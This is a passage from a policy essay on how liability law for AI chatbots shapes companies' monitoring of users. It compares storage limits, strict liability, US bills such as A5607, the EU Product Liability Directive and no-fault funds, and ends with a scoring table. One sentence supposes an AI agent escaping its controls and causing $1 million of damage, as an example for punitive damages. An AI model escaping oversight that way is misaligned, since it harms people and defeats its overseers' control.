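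A legislature could also discourage needless storage. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill, A5607, that would generally limit the storage of chat logs to two years and restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling. That limit is generous, since Anthropic already deletes the text of flagged conversations within two years. Deleting records sooner would help protect users from government requests as well as from hackers and plaintiffs. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts.

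Illinois has shown that privacy lawsuits can change a large company's behaviour. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people claim at least $1,000 when a company collects scans of their faces without consent, and requires companies to destroy scans they no longer need. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action under the act. In November 2021 it announced it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the settlement may have been only part of the reason. Even so, the case is evidence against Volokh's doubts about privacy suits.

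### Strict liability

The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison between negligence and strict liability in 1980. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does. Under strict liability, the company pays for those accidents too.

Suppose a companion chatbot earns its maker $50 a year from each teenager, after paying for all reasonable precautions, but still does $60 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the company isn't liable if it takes those precautions, so it keeps the $50 and continues the service. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 a year on each teenager, so it would stop serving them. That is the right result if nobody else benefits. But if each teenager also gets $30 of value, the total benefit is $80, and society loses when the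 service ends. Free and cheap chatbots give much of their value to users, so strict liability could lead companies to withdraw too many services.

Strict liability corrects one of the distortions that vague negligence standards create. The company in the earlier example bought wasteful monitoring to impress juries and rejected a worthwhile improvement to its model that no jury would notice. If it had to pay for all the harm no matter how careful it had been, it would reject the monitoring and buy the improvement.

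Surveillance that prevents payouts would still be profitable. If scanning cost the company $500,000 and prevented $800,000 of harm, the company would scan even if users would together pay $2 million to keep their conversations private. Strict liability makes the company pay for injuries but not for lost privacy. Records would also keep some of their value in court, because a plaintiff must still prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and a transcript may show that it didn't.

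Legislators have proposed several versions of strict liability. New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It would also limit data storage, which makes it the most direct attempt to combine strict liability with privacy, though it was still in committee in November 2026. In Congress, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make developers responsible despite reasonable care, and Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make suits by third parties easier. Such a rule would matter more to people harmed by a chatbot user than a rule that protects only users would.

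Other federal bills stay closer to existing law. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and failures to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Companies would still be uncertain about what counts as "reasonable", and that uncertainty leads them to collect proof of care.

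*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, limits strict liability to disasters. It applies when one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify. However, the bill adds up harm over any 12-month period, so 100 separate deaths in a year might qualify if a court found that one model had caused them. A company near that total would suddenly have a strong reason to watch its users more closely.

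Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the best-known academic case for strict liability for AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to activities already subject to strict liability, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that legislatures should consider requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

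Ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for. In a post for LawAI, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that the company can pay for but that reveal a risk of something far worse. For example, if an AI agent escaped its controls and did $1 million of damage, a court might add a much larger sum because the same fault could have caused a catastrophe.

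In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots" without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Judges would need good evidence to estimate this, and much of it would be in companies' internal records, which companies would have more reason not to create under this rule.

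Strict liability may also be an expensive way to compensate people. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that it could leave potential victims worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the extra safety was worth. Companies can pass liability costs on through their prices, so users could pay for lawyers and insurers to provide compensation that their health insurance already partly covers.

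### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

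The directive's evidence rules help people who can't examine how a complex product works. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

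These rules reward a company for keeping records of its tests, updates and safety decisions, because those records would make it easier to rebut a presumption. But a conversation that the company never stored is not at its disposal, so missing chat logs would not automatically count against it. Stored chats could even help the claimant. EU data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, although a company may argue that it needs the data to defend itself in court.

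The directive is therefore likely to increase records about models more than records about users, which is preferable. But if judges often presumed a defect when a company had deleted the only transcript, companies would soon start keeping everyone's conversations for longer.

### Compensation without lawsuits

Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated accident victims regardless of fault. People injured by medical treatment can claim from a state scheme, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The scheme makes care available to many people who would never win a lawsuit, but a doctor's mistake adds little to that doctor's own costs.

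The scheme has not eliminated defensive medicine. Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey (2006) interviewed New Zealand doctors who had faced complaints and found that some had begun to practise defensively. Patients can still complain to an official commissioner, and a complaint can threaten a doctor's reputation. The interviews don't show how common the problem is, or whether doctors in New Zealand order fewer unnecessary tests than they would if patients could sue.

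Virginia and Florida created smaller schemes in the late 1980s for babies who suffer severe brain or spinal-cord injuries at birth. Fees from doctors and hospitals help pay for the children's care, and the families generally give up the right to sue. These funds are a weak test of defensive practice because they cover so few injuries. An obstetrician deciding whether to perform a Caesarean can't know whether the baby would qualify, so the fear of a lawsuit remains.

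A fund for people injured by chatbots could charge companies a fixed amount for each user. Keeping logs or calling the police would not lower a company's bill, so the fund would give it no reason to over-monitor. However, the company would also save nothing by making its chatbot safer. Charging more to companies whose chatbots injured more people would restore the incentive to improve safety, but also the incentive to use surveillance to prevent claims.

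The fund's administrators would also have to decide which injuries a chatbot had caused, and many of the claims would involve suicide. New Zealand restricts some payments for self-inflicted injuries, and a chatbot fund with the same restriction would exclude many of the families now suing. The administrators would need transcripts to decide the remaining claims, though families could often supply them from the user's account.

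### How the designs score

Hardly anyone has measured the effects of these designs at an AI company, so the scores in this table are judgements based on the arguments and on evidence from other fields. "Good" means the design helps with the problem in that column, and "poor" means it does little or makes the problem worse.

| Design | Over-monitoring | Under-monitoring | Compensation | Deterrence |
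|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage cap | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Immunity except for recklessness | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Safe harbour | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Poor if protection is complete | Depends on the standard |
| No duty to search | Fair | Poor | Poor for missed threats | Fair, if suits over design continue |
| Duty to act on existing knowledge | Good, if a warning to the user is enough | Fair | Fair | Fair |
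| Liability for both missed threats and false reports | Good, if the payments are balanced | Fair | Good | Good |
| Strict liability | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Strict liability with limits on storage | Good | Fair | Good, if families keep transcripts | Good |
| EU product rules | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| No-fault fund with a fixed charge | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
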